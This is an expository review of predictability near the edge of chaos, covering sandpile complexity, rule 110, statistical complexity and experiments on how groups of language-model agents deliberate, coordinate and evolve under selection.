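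Moore and Nilsson, in *The Computational Complexity of Sandpiles*, proved that predicting the final state of a sandpile is P-complete in three or more dimensions. They showed how to build a computer circuit out of grains:

- A wire is a line of cells that are each one grain short of toppling. If the first cell topples, the rest follow one after another. A wire that topples means "true", and one that doesn't means "false".
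- An OR gate is a cell where wires meet that is one grain short of toppling, so a signal on either incoming wire sets it off.
- An AND gate is a cell that is two grains short, so it needs signals on both.

Predicting the output of such a circuit is known to be P-complete. In three dimensions, wires can pass over one another, so a pile can contain any circuit of this kind. Predicting the pile is therefore at least as hard as predicting the circuit.

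In one dimension, there is a shortcut. A cell in a row topples when it has two grains, sending one to each side. Take a row of ten cells:

0 1 1 1 1 2 1 1 1 0

The avalanche spreads from the 2 until it reaches the 0s at positions 1 and 10, then retreats and leaves a single 0 somewhere in between. Each toppling sends one grain left and one right, so the centre of mass can't move. This fixes the position of the remaining 0 at 1 + 10 − 6, or 5, without any simulation:

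1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1

Moore and Nilsson repeat this calculation for each 2 in the row. A row of 1,000 cells that all start with two grains needs about 84 million topplings to settle, but their method takes at most 1,000 steps, each a short search and a sum. They also give a parallel method fast enough to put the problem in NC.

How hard it is to predict the two-dimensional sandpile that Bak and colleagues made famous was still an open problem in late 2026. Wires on a flat grid can't pass over one another, and circuits of AND and OR gates without crossings can be solved quickly in parallel. Concha-Vega, Loubière and Perrot (2026), in *Non-Uniform and Weighted Crossing Gates in Two-Dimensional Sandpiles*, cite a proof that no arrangement of grains on the standard grid lets two toppling signals cross without interfering. They show that crossings are possible on some altered grids, such as one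 where a cell has eight neighbours and sends more grains to some than to others. *Embedding arbitrary Boolean circuits into fungal automata with arbitrary update sequences* (2026) cites another two-dimensional variant, with separate horizontal and vertical steps, that is P-complete.

A recent proof about a different rule shows why the impossibility of crossings isn't conclusive. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson, October 2026) solved a problem open since 1997. Under this rule, each cell on a square grid takes the majority state of its four neighbours and keeps its own state in a tie. The proof uses a signal for both "true" and "false", with "false" arriving two steps later, instead of representing "false" by the absence of a signal. Signals encoded this way can cross.

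The method may not transfer easily to sandpiles, because a pile's final state does not depend on the order in which its cells topple and so does not directly show arrival times. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson confirm that the standard two-dimensional sandpile remains unsolved.

Their result also matters for the prediction claim because the majority rule is orderly but hard to predict. From any start, an n × n grid whose edges join up settles into a fixed pattern or a two-step cycle after a number of steps at most proportional to n², yet predicting a cell before then is P-complete. Some chaotic rules are easy to predict. The rule that makes a cell 1 when exactly one of its neighbours is 1 has the shortcut described at the start, and Moore and Nilsson mention a class of automata with similar algebraic shortcuts. By this measure, difficulty does not peak at the boundary or rise steadily with chaos.

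### Rule 110 and the difference between worst and typical cases

Rule 110, the best-known hard rule, does fit Wolfram's conjecture. It has two states and a three-cell neighbourhood, and it is the standard example of class 4. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) explains how to write a starting row that makes the rule imitate any given Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

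That alone doesn't make the rule hard to predict. The earliest constructions ran exponentially more slowly than the machine they imitated. If imitating n steps of the machine takes 2ⁿ steps of the automaton, a million steps of rule 110 carry out only about 20 steps of the machine, which are easy to work out directly. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then found a construction whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) notes that this proved predicting rule 110 is P-complete.

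*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) takes this to mean that finding a cell's later state under rule 110 requires simulating every step in order, which is more than the proof shows. The proof limits parallel speed-ups only if P-complete problems have no fast parallel solution, which is believed but unproven. Even then, it rules out only the enormous speed-ups that define NC. A method that needed a tenth of the steps, or even the square root of their number, would still be possible.

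P-completeness describes the worst case. It means that some starting states are hard to predict, and the proofs construct such states by building circuits. In the construction for the majority rule, each circuit component is a block of 153 × 153 cells. A random patch of that size has a one in 2²³⁴⁰⁹ chance of matching any given block. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson point out that research on random starts addresses different questions, such as when one state will take over the grid. Random starts under the majority rule might be easy to predict even though the circuits are not.

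P-complete rules can also be easy to predict by other measures, such as how much two people must communicate to predict the outcome together when each knows half of the starting row. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* describes automata that imitate a Turing machine very slowly, though with only a polynomial slowdown. For one of these automata, the prediction problem is P-complete, but a row 1,000 times as long requires only about ten times as much communication.

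Langton's suggestion about the halting problem has a similar limit. A rule near the transition might have some rows whose long-term behavior nobody can determine, even though the random rows Langton ran there eventually settled.

### How much a forecaster has to remember

So far the forecaster has known the rule and the starting state. Suppose instead that the forecaster has only a long series of past observations. Two quantities describe how difficult prediction is in this case.

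The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next observation that remains when the entire past is known, in bits per step. It measures how random the series is, and no forecaster can remove this uncertainty. Statistical complexity measures how much of the past the best possible forecaster has to remember. To calculate it, we put two pasts in the same group whenever they lead to the same forecast for everything that follows. If the series is in group i with probability pᵢ, then

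C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit per toss, the highest possible for two outcomes. Its statistical complexity is 0, because past tosses don't matter and every past belongs to the same group. A series that alternates between 0 and 1 is the reverse. The next observation is certain, but the forecaster has to remember which of the two comes next:

| Series | Entropy rate | Statistical complexity |
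|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 alternating | 0 | 1 bit |
| a repeating cycle of eight steps | 0 | 3 bits |
| a 0 after every 1, and a fair coin toss after every 0 | 0.67 bits | 0.92 bits |
| fair coin | 1 bit | 0 |

Crutchfield and Young's work on a simple equation, mentioned earlier, found a peak in statistical complexity at the onset of chaos. Their example was the logistic map, which produces each number from the last:

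x(t + 1) = r x(t)(1 − x(t))

When r is a little above 3, the numbers alternate between two values. As r rises, the cycle lengthens to 4 steps, then 8, then 16, and each doubling adds one bit to what the forecaster has to remember. The doublings come closer together until, at r ≈ 3.57, the cycle becomes infinitely long and chaos begins. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) reports that statistical complexity becomes infinite at this point. At r = 4, well inside the chaotic range, it can be zero, because if we record only whether each number is above or below ½, the series is as random as flips of a fair coin.

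*Computational capabilities at the edge of chaos for one dimensional system* (2019) describes a similar pattern in a cellular automaton that moved from order to chaos as one entry of its rule table varied continuously. A related measure of stored structure was low when the entropy rate was close to zero, rose as the entropy rate increased, then fell to zero when the pattern was completely random.

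This is strong support for the prediction claim if "hard to predict" means needing a lot of memory, but not every system has the peak. If a coin that always lands heads is gradually made fairer, the series of flips goes from perfectly regular to completely random, yet its statistical complexity stays at zero throughout. High complexity also doesn't require a boundary, since a clock that repeats every 1,024 steps needs 10 bits however stable it is. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* compares several kinds of system, including cellular automata and models of magnets, and finds that complexity depends on entropy in very different ways.

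Complexity and randomness make prediction hard in different ways. At the onset of chaos in the logistic map, the entropy rate is still zero, so a forecaster with enough memory could predict the series perfectly.

A forecaster who can accept small errors doesn't need infinite memory at the onset of chaos either. Just after the cycle doubles from 8 steps to 16, the 16 values form 8 close pairs. Someone who remembers 3 bits instead of 4 can't tell the members of a pair apart, but will still be nearly right.

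### Asking for less detail

Many systems that resist exact prediction can still be predicted at a larger scale. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but we can forecast the temperature without following the molecules. Physicists call this coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that keeps only large-scale features.

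In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells of cellular automata into larger "supercells", looked at the row only at regular intervals, and searched for a new rule that the supercells would follow. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that simplifying the starting row and then running the new rule must give the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying the final row.

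The chaotic rule with the shortcut shows how this can work. We can divide the row into pairs of cells, keep only the left cell of each pair, and look at every second step. After two steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells two places to its left and right was 1, and 0 otherwise. For each cell we kept, those two cells are the left cells of the neighbouring pairs, so the shorter row follows a rule of its own and we can ignore the other half of the cells.

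In this case, the new rule is the same as the old one, and the shorter row is just as chaotic. A coarse description isn't necessarily more predictable, as Israeli and Goldenfeld point out. But they also found coarse-grained versions of automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, including at least one automaton that can imitate any computer. The coarse version of rule 110 was predictable and much simpler than the original.

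This doesn't contradict the proof that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, because the coarse version leaves out details the proof depends on. Someone using rule 110 as a computer needs to know the state of one particular cell, and the coarse version can't provide it. Whether class 4 automata are hard to predict therefore depends partly on which details the forecaster needs.

Coarse-graining is least effective where fluctuations occur at every scale, as they do in a critical state. Averaging over many of the avalanches described earlier smooths out the variation between them, but the number required grows with σ. Estimating the average size with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 avalanches at σ = 0.5, 900 at σ = 0.9 and 9,900 at σ = 0.99. At σ = 1, in a system of unlimited size, the average is infinite, so no number of avalanches is enough to estimate it.

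## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Researchers can test groups of AI agents more directly than they can test brains or ecosystems. They can restart the same group from the same point, change a few words, and compare everything the agents write afterwards. Since 2024, they have used this method to study how groups of agents deliberate, agree on names, pass on posts and make mistakes.

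Almost none of these experiments involve selection. In the committees, naming games, long tasks and conversations below, every agent stays in the group however badly it performs. The results can show how orderly or unstable a group is, but not how competition would change it. The few experiments with selection, described last, did not measure order or chaos. Most of the studies also used small or older models, and stronger ones may behave differently.

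### Committees that change their decisions after harmless rewording

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, gave committees of five agents 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. Each scenario offered three options. The committees deliberated for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and up to 15 earlier arguments. It then wrote its own argument and divided its preference among the options.

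A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and usually picks at random among the likely ones. In their main experiment, Shimao and colleagues removed this randomness by always taking the token with the highest score and fixing every other setting. Repeated runs then matched word for word.

Next the researchers varied the wording or formatting of each scenario without changing its content. Besides the original, they used ten rephrased versions and nine that differed only in formatting. The committees diverged over the rounds and often reached different decisions. In some scenarios, the decision depended heavily on which version the committee had read.

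When the agents each gave a single independent judgment instead of deliberating, the rewording often changed fewer decisions, especially in the most sensitive scenarios. The wording therefore has some effect even without deliberation, and deliberation tends to increase it.

### How fast the committees drift apart

To measure the drift, Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preferences after each round. If the average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in one run and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in another, the distance between the two runs is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. D(t) is the average distance between all pairs of runs after round t. They fitted a straight line to ln D(t) from round 3 to round 20 and took its slope as the growth rate, Λ. At that rate, the distance doubles every 0.69/Λ rounds.

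They also tested committees that ran on commercial models over the internet. These services can give different answers to the same question even with the randomness setting at zero, so here the comparison was between repeated runs with identical wording. In one health scenario, the results were:

| Committee | Growth rate per round | Rounds to double | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
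| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 13 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 | 5 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 13 | 2.4 times |

Mixing models and assigning roles each made the committee less stable, but the committee was more stable with both than with mixed models alone, so adding variety does not always increase instability.

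Shortening the agents' memory also lowered the growth rate. It fell in all four scenarios tested when agents saw only the last 3 arguments instead of 15, and in both scenarios tested when they saw only one. Shimao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents amplify small differences by repeatedly reacting to old arguments. Removing the special instructions given to the chair, the agent that draws the discussion together, lowered the growth rate in five scenarios, but the effect was clear in only two.

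### Why a positive growth rate is not enough

Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the committees are chaotic, and a positive slope over 20 rounds has simpler explanations. For example, if each round adds an independent random nudge to each committee's position, and existing differences neither grow nor shrink, the distance between two committees grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, not exponentially. A straight line fitted to ln D(t) from round 3 to round 20 still has a slope of about 0.051.

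Three of the four rates in the table are close to that figure or below it. Even the highest, 0.0947, is slightly less than the 0.102 we would get if distance grew in proportion to time. Since the commercial services add new randomness in every round, we can't conclude from these rates that the committees themselves amplify differences.

The experiment without randomness is better evidence, but the agents read the reworded scenario again in every round, so the change in wording keeps affecting them. Suppose a committee shrinks its existing differences by 10% per round, as an ordered system would, while the wording adds the same small amount each time. The differences would still more than triple between rounds 3 and 20. A cleaner test would make a single change in only one round and keep everything else the same.

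Even if 0.0947 were a true exponential rate, the forecast-horizon formula implies that differences would take 24 rounds to grow tenfold, which is longer than the whole deliberation. These committees are hard to predict partly because they already differ noticeably in the early rounds.

### Changing one token

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, came closer to the cleaner test. They again used a five-agent committee without randomness. They briefly altered the numbers inside the model while an agent was writing one chosen token, then let it continue normally. They compared points where the top two tokens had almost the same score with points where one scored clearly higher.

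The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials at the close choices and in none of 2,560 at the clear ones. An eighth of the trials in each group were controls with no alteration. The largest alterations were as big as the model's internal state, too large to count as small disturbances. Without the two largest sizes, the text still changed in 142 of 3,840 trials at close choices and in none of 1,920 at clear ones.

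Alterations designed to narrow the gap between the two best tokens changed the text 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those designed to widen it.

Small disturbances therefore behave differently in these committees than in a smooth system such as the weather. The agents share only text, so a disturbance reaches the others only if it changes a token, which is immediately a visible difference. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, likewise found that nearly identical runs of a single model separate in sudden jumps. The branching ratio, σ, suits these systems better than the growth rate, Λ, because σ counts separate changes, whereas Λ describes the steady growth of very small differences.

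Most changes to the text may have little effect on what the agents prefer or decide. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 altered texts through the rest of the deliberation. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only four changed the agents' preferences or decision, including three that led to a different final decision. They chose these cases from those where the text had already changed, so the figures don't show how often a random disturbance would alter a decision.

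The main tests covered one small model and one health-financing problem. In five further scenarios, the text changed in 542 of 3,640 trials when the choice was close and in 3 of 1,820 when it was clear. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai also note that they did not compare the committee with an agent working alone, so the experiment can't show that a group amplifies changes more than a single agent would.

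### Naming games that become more predictable with size

In another type of experiment, larger groups were easier to predict. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Ariel Flint and colleagues had agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games.

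An agent can have only 1,365 different memories of this kind, so Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run directly. They did this for four language models and eleven pairs of words.

Nearly all the populations agreed on a word. In small ones, either word could win, but as the population grew, one word won more and more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", for example, "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at four increasing population sizes. Above some threshold size, the same word always won. The threshold was as low as 2 agents for one combination of model and word pair and about 10,000 for another.

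The explanation comes from a mean-field equation, which ignores individual agents and follows only the proportions of the population. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term covers agents that leave memory k, since every game updates a player's memory, and the second covers agents that acquire it. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, and then has probability Pₖ(i, j) of ending up with memory k.

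This equation is deterministic, so the same starting proportions always lead to the same result. In a finite population, chance makes the proportions deviate from this path, but the deviations get smaller as the population grows. If each agent picks its first word by tossing a coin, the share choosing one of the words has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among 24 agents and 0.5 percentage points among 10,000.

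Sometimes agreement on either word is stable. Each outcome then has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. A small population can cross from one basin to the other by chance, but a very large one almost never does. In other cases, agreement on one word is unstable, so a large population moves away from it. For two word pairs, large populations of Llama agents never agreed, because agreement on either word was not fully stable.

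Chance therefore makes the outcome hardest to predict in small populations, and this difficulty is unrelated to a boundary between order and chaos. A predictable population can still be easy to disturb. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* reports that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranges from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model. Experiments with human groups have put it at about 25%.

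Other mean-field predictions have failed. Models of populations under selection often assume that behaviour shifts smoothly as incentives get stronger. In preregistered tests, *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found no smooth shift in any population.

### Error cascades in long tasks

In *World Model Science*, Xinyuan Song and Zekun Cai looked for signs of criticality in single agents working on long tasks, including puzzles, customer service and simulated housework. At each step, they compared the task state implied by the agent's actions with the true state and gave the step an error between 0 and 1. They defined a cascade as an unbroken series of steps with errors above a threshold, and its size as the sum of those errors.

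As the puzzles got longer, the largest cascade grew from 7 to 490. Avalanches in a sandpile also get larger as the grid grows, but cascades of errors can get larger in longer tasks even if no error causes another. If an agent makes one early mistake and never notices it, the cascade lasts for the rest of the task, so a longer task produces a larger cascade.

In the customer-service tasks, the cascade sizes fitted a power law with a cutoff and a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve) better than a plain power law. Song and Cai also tried a model in which the agent is either right or wrong at each step and has a fixed chance of switching. This model reproduced more of the clustering than independent errors did. Its cascades have a typical length, unlike avalanches in a critical state.

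Song and Cai also measured how differences between runs of a puzzle grew, depending on how deeply its steps relied on earlier ones. At a depth of one, exponential growth usually fitted better. At depths of two to eight, a power law (growth as a power of time) fitted better in about two thirds of cases, which they describe as consistent with weak chaos. But the differences stopped growing after 7 to 12 steps, leaving few points to tell the two curves apart. The power law's average advantage in AIC, the standard score for comparing such fits, was less than 0.7, and analysts usually want at least 2.

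Failures were also hard to foresee under normal conditions. When Song and Cai added stress to a puzzle, the amount of stress distinguished runs that collapsed from runs that didn't with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Early warning signs that arose naturally in customer service tasks scored only 0.62, about the same as task difficulty did.

Song and Cai call the behaviour "structured critical dynamics" but conclude that the evidence does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

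### Power laws in societies of agents

Venkatesh and Cui (2026) make a stronger claim in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* They ran groups of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning and reasoning tasks and recorded more than 1.5 million interactions. Agents could delegate parts of a task, revise or contradict one another's claims, and merge claims. They defined a cascade as everything that followed from a single original claim.

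Most cascades were small, but the largest contained 1,320 events. Venkatesh and Cui found that a power law with a cutoff fitted the sizes better than a lognormal distribution or a pure power law. The exponent for whole cascades was 2.22. They concluded that coordination operates "near criticality".

The comparison with the lognormal distribution is useful evidence that the tail is heavy. The comparison with a pure power law is less informative because adding a cutoff parameter can never make the best fit worse. Neither comparison shows that the groups are near a critical state. Venkatesh and Cui base that conclusion on a branching model in which cascade sizes vary most when σ is about 1, but they don't report a measured value of σ. Their records link each claim to the claims it came from, so one could estimate σ by counting the branches.

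The exponents also give little support to the idea. The simplest critical branching process has an exponent of 1.5, not 2.22. Systems that share the same kind of critical state should also have similar exponents, but the measured exponents ranged from 1.82 to 3.07 across tasks and patterns of communication.

Venkatesh and Cui's own explanation for the heavy tail doesn't require a critical state either. Agents were more likely to respond to claims that had already attracted many responses, and this kind of reinforcement can produce power laws by itself.

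The largest cascades grew with the number of agents, by a factor of about 34 between 8 and 512 agents according to the fitted curve. But larger groups also had more work and started more cascades, and the largest of many draws from a heavy-tailed distribution tends to exceed the largest of a few. Venkatesh and Cui use this principle to predict the growth closely, without assuming any change in how near the group is to a boundary.

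As groups and cascades grew, agents merged a smaller share of the work they had branched into, and 68% of runs with the most intense coordination failed. Prompting agents to merge claims when too many branches were open raised success rates by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and the pattern of communication.

### Conversations that settle into attractors

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that long conversations tend to end up in recurring states, even though small changes can redirect a committee. They had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers, and subtracted the average for the topic.

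When both agents used the same model, the debates began in much the same region and then moved toward a region characteristic of that model. Repeated runs returned to similar regions, and so did conversations in which neither agent had a side to defend. When two different models talked, their final responses were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way toward its partner's usual region, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%.

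Ko and Geiping's repeated runs are better evidence than their distance score. To get the score, they divide the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's responses, and they treat any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the distance between two sets of points already includes the spread of both, so the score can't fall below 1. Two completely overlapping sets with the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

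Ko and Geiping also cite more extreme cases. When a model repeatedly paraphrases a text, it can end up alternating between two versions, like a cellular automaton in Wolfram's class 2. In tests by Anthropic, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols.

These results are compatible with those from the committees, because chaotic systems also have attractors, which are sets of states that a system approaches. The weather stays within the range of the local climate, although nobody can forecast a particular day months ahead. Similarly, a conversation may reliably take on a model's style while its conclusion depends on a few words near the start.

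The two studies also measured different things, preferences among policy options in one and the general character of the text in the other. Ko and Geiping tracked the agents' opinions and found that some models moved toward the middle, one changed sides, and another kept an extreme view throughout. Finding out whether the conversations are ordered or chaotic would require starting two almost identical conversations and seeing whether they grow more or less alike.

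### Measurements that can locate a transition

A few studies do measure how far a group is from a transition. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed agents the opinions of everyone in their group and measured how strongly they followed the majority. If the two options count as +1 and −1, and m is the average opinion, the probability of choosing +1 is

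P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where β is the majority force. When opinions are evenly split, β is also a branching ratio. Changing one opinion in a group of N shifts m by 2/N, which changes each agent's probability by β/N. Over the whole group, an average of β agents then choose differently. If β is below 1, a small majority fades away. If it is above 1, the majority grows and the group can agree.

For most of the models tested, β fell as the group got larger, so in a large enough group β would drop below 1 and the agents would fail to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to agents being worse at detecting a slight majority in a longer list of opinions. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), however, β stayed about the same or rose slightly in three other models as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

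The value β = 1 marks a critical state but not an edge of chaos, because disturbances die out on both sides of the transition, as they do in the simple model of a magnet. For example, once a group with β = 2 has nearly agreed, changing one opinion causes only about 0.17 further changes.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied whether posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post, then decided whether to share it too. To predict what the whole network would do, Baumann and Starnini asked a single agent to make this decision 200 times for each combination of the number of accounts followed and the number that had shared the post.

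The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the fraction of initial sharers at which a post suddenly reached most of the network. They were accurate only if they included how many accounts each agent followed. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but was much more likely to share one that 20 of its 100 contacts had shared.

In this calculation, how much a small error in the measured response changes the forecast depends on 1/(1 − σ), where σ is the average number of further links that one active link activates. This factor, which is also the formula for average avalanche size, grows without limit as σ approaches 1, the tipping point. This supports one form of the claim that prediction is hardest at the edge, in which the forecaster's model of the agents is slightly wrong. But agents could not take back a shared post, so the tipping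 point separates small cascades from large ones rather than order from chaos.

Researchers could look for an edge of chaos in a committee by varying its memory length in small steps. At each length, they would change one message in a repeatable run and count how many agents changed their next response as a result. The edge would be at the length where σ crosses 1. Lesmana and colleagues found the edge in EvoSK with similar paired runs. The committee test would also need larger groups, because a transition among five agents is too blurred to locate clearly. Shimao and colleagues tried three memory lengths and found less divergence at the shorter ones, but they did not show that a committee crossed from chaos to order.

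Testing the prediction claim requires a separate measure of unpredictability. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) measures it by running eight parallel copies of a population and comparing which options become popular in each. The study covers 13 populations of agents and a human comparison group, under weak and strong social influence. Two levels of influence can show whether unpredictability rises or falls, but at least three are needed to find a peak between order and chaos.

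### Experiments with selection

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put agents under selection. Twenty agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and earned money for every answer. In one market, agents paid a fine for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid for each token they wrote. New agents, with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' instructions, replaced those that went bankrupt. Agents received neither the market's rules nor any feedback.

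Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second, where agents had evolved to answer without working through the problem. In eight of the second market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a third condition, in which they removed agents at random to measure drift. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may tend to make instructions more careful.

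This experiment shows that selection can quickly change a population of agents, including in ways that nobody rewards directly. It provides no evidence about order or chaos, because the agents never communicated, so a change in one could not cause a change in another.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents did interact. The agents played a game in which they could donate to one another, and the top half of each generation survived to advise the next. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o, but the experiment had no control for drift.

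*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who copy the models and instructions of more successful users, with occasional random changes. The population kept fluctuating around an attractor rather than settling on a single combination. These fluctuations are in which models and instructions users choose, so they don't show whether a small change in one agent's behaviour would die out or spread to the others.

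## Whether selection among AI agents would lead to the boundary

The worry about competition among AI agents needs both the evolution claim and the prediction claim. For a population of agents, the evolution claim rests on five premises:

1. People keep or replace agents according to how well they perform.
2. Some trait that passes from one version of an agent to the next determines how strongly it reacts to other agents.
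3. Agents perform best when the population is near the boundary.
4. Selecting individual agents moves the whole population there.
5. The people who run the agents do not hold the population somewhere else.

No experiment described in the last section tests all five, so most of the relevant evidence comes from simpler models of learning and trading.

### What people select agents for

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that developers build teams of language-model agents mostly by trial and error. Developers adjust, for example, the number of agents or how the team is organised, and judge the result by its score on a particular task. This is a kind of selection, although the paper is an argument for a better method, not a survey of what companies do.

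Fan and colleagues object that such scores don't separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of spending more on computing. They propose dividing a team's score by the best score a single agent can reach on the same budget. Neither measure would show whether a small change spreads through the team. Two teams can have the same average score even if one gives consistent answers and the other's answers depend on trivial details of wording.

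Inheritance is easier for software than for animals, because developers can copy instructions, memory lengths and time limits exactly. Copied instructions were enough to transform the population in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. But unlike animals, many agents in use run on the same few models, so a company that switches models, perhaps because the new one is cheaper, changes all its agents at once. The first premise is therefore plausible, but people may select for performance that has little to do with how agents react to one another.

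### Learning in complicated games

Models of learning support the second premise. In these models, whether players' behaviour ever settles down can depend on how long they remember and how sharply they respond. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated two players who repeatedly play the same game, each with 50 possible moves. They drew the payoffs for every pair of moves at random and kept them fixed.

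The players learn in much the same way as the agents in EvoSK. Each player keeps a score, Q, for every move and updates it after each round:

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Πᵢⱼxⱼ(t)

Here Πᵢⱼ is the payoff of move i against the opponent's move j, and xⱼ is the probability that the opponent plays j. As before, α is close to 0 for players with long memories. A player chooses move i with probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ), where β measures how strongly the player favours moves with high scores.

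When learning is slow, only the ratio β/α matters. Suppose one move's payoff is always one unit higher than another's. The gap between their scores grows until forgetting holds it at 1/α, and the player then chooses the better move e^(β/α) times as often as the other. That is 1.6 times if β/α is 0.5 and 148 times if it is 5. A long memory (small α) therefore has the same effect as a strong preference for successful moves (large β), and both make a player react strongly to what the opponent does.

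The outcome also depends on how much the players' interests conflict. If one player's gain is always the other's loss and memories are short, play converges to fixed strategies. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, it usually cycles or becomes chaotic. In the most irregular games, a player might favour a move for a while and later choose it with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The players' total payoff fluctuated in bursts separated by calm periods, as prices do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer note that experiments with people yield fitted values of α and β that suggest real decisions may fall near or inside the chaotic region, although most of those experiments used games with few moves.

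The chaos often involved many independent directions of change, so an observer would almost never find a past situation similar enough to the present to learn from. Galla and Farmer conjecture that no learning method could master some of these games. This kind of unpredictability is greatest well inside the chaotic regime, not at its edge.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to any number of players, p. They calculated where play stops converging to a single equilibrium when each player has a very large number of moves. For unrelated payoffs, the limit is β/α = 1/√(e(p − 1)), where e is 2.718:

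| Players | Largest β/α at which play settles | How much more often players then choose a move that pays one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 0.06 | 1.06 times |

One unit is how much payoffs typically vary between moves when everyone else plays at random. With a hundred players, even a slight preference for better moves can keep play from settling. A population could therefore cross the boundary by growing, without selection or a change in any agent.

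This seems to conflict with the naming games, in which larger populations were easier to predict, but players in a naming game all want to match. In the model of Sanders and colleagues, players with long memories settle into one of several equilibria when their payoffs are aligned, and become chaotic only when their interests conflict.

It is harder to say how far the calculation applies to real agents. In the calculation, every player's payoff depends on the moves of all the others, whereas an agent in a large market may deal with only a few. Sanders and colleagues could simulate only a few players, because a game with ten players and ten moves each requires 100 billion payoffs. They report that most of the play that did not settle was chaotic, but they did not publish the growth rates behind that statement. Some games behaved chaotically for a long time and then suddenly settled.

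Both studies kept α and β fixed, so they show that a heritable trait could set a population's distance from the boundary, but not which values selection would favour.

### The minority game

Researchers have experimented with selection in a simpler game, the minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, such as buying or selling, and those on the smaller side win. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) compares the players to drivers looking for the less crowded road.

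All players know which side won in each of the last M rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history. Here is one for M = 3:

| Last three winning sides | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each player receives two random strategies at the start and always uses the one that would have won more often so far. The players never communicate, but each one's success depends on what the others have learned.

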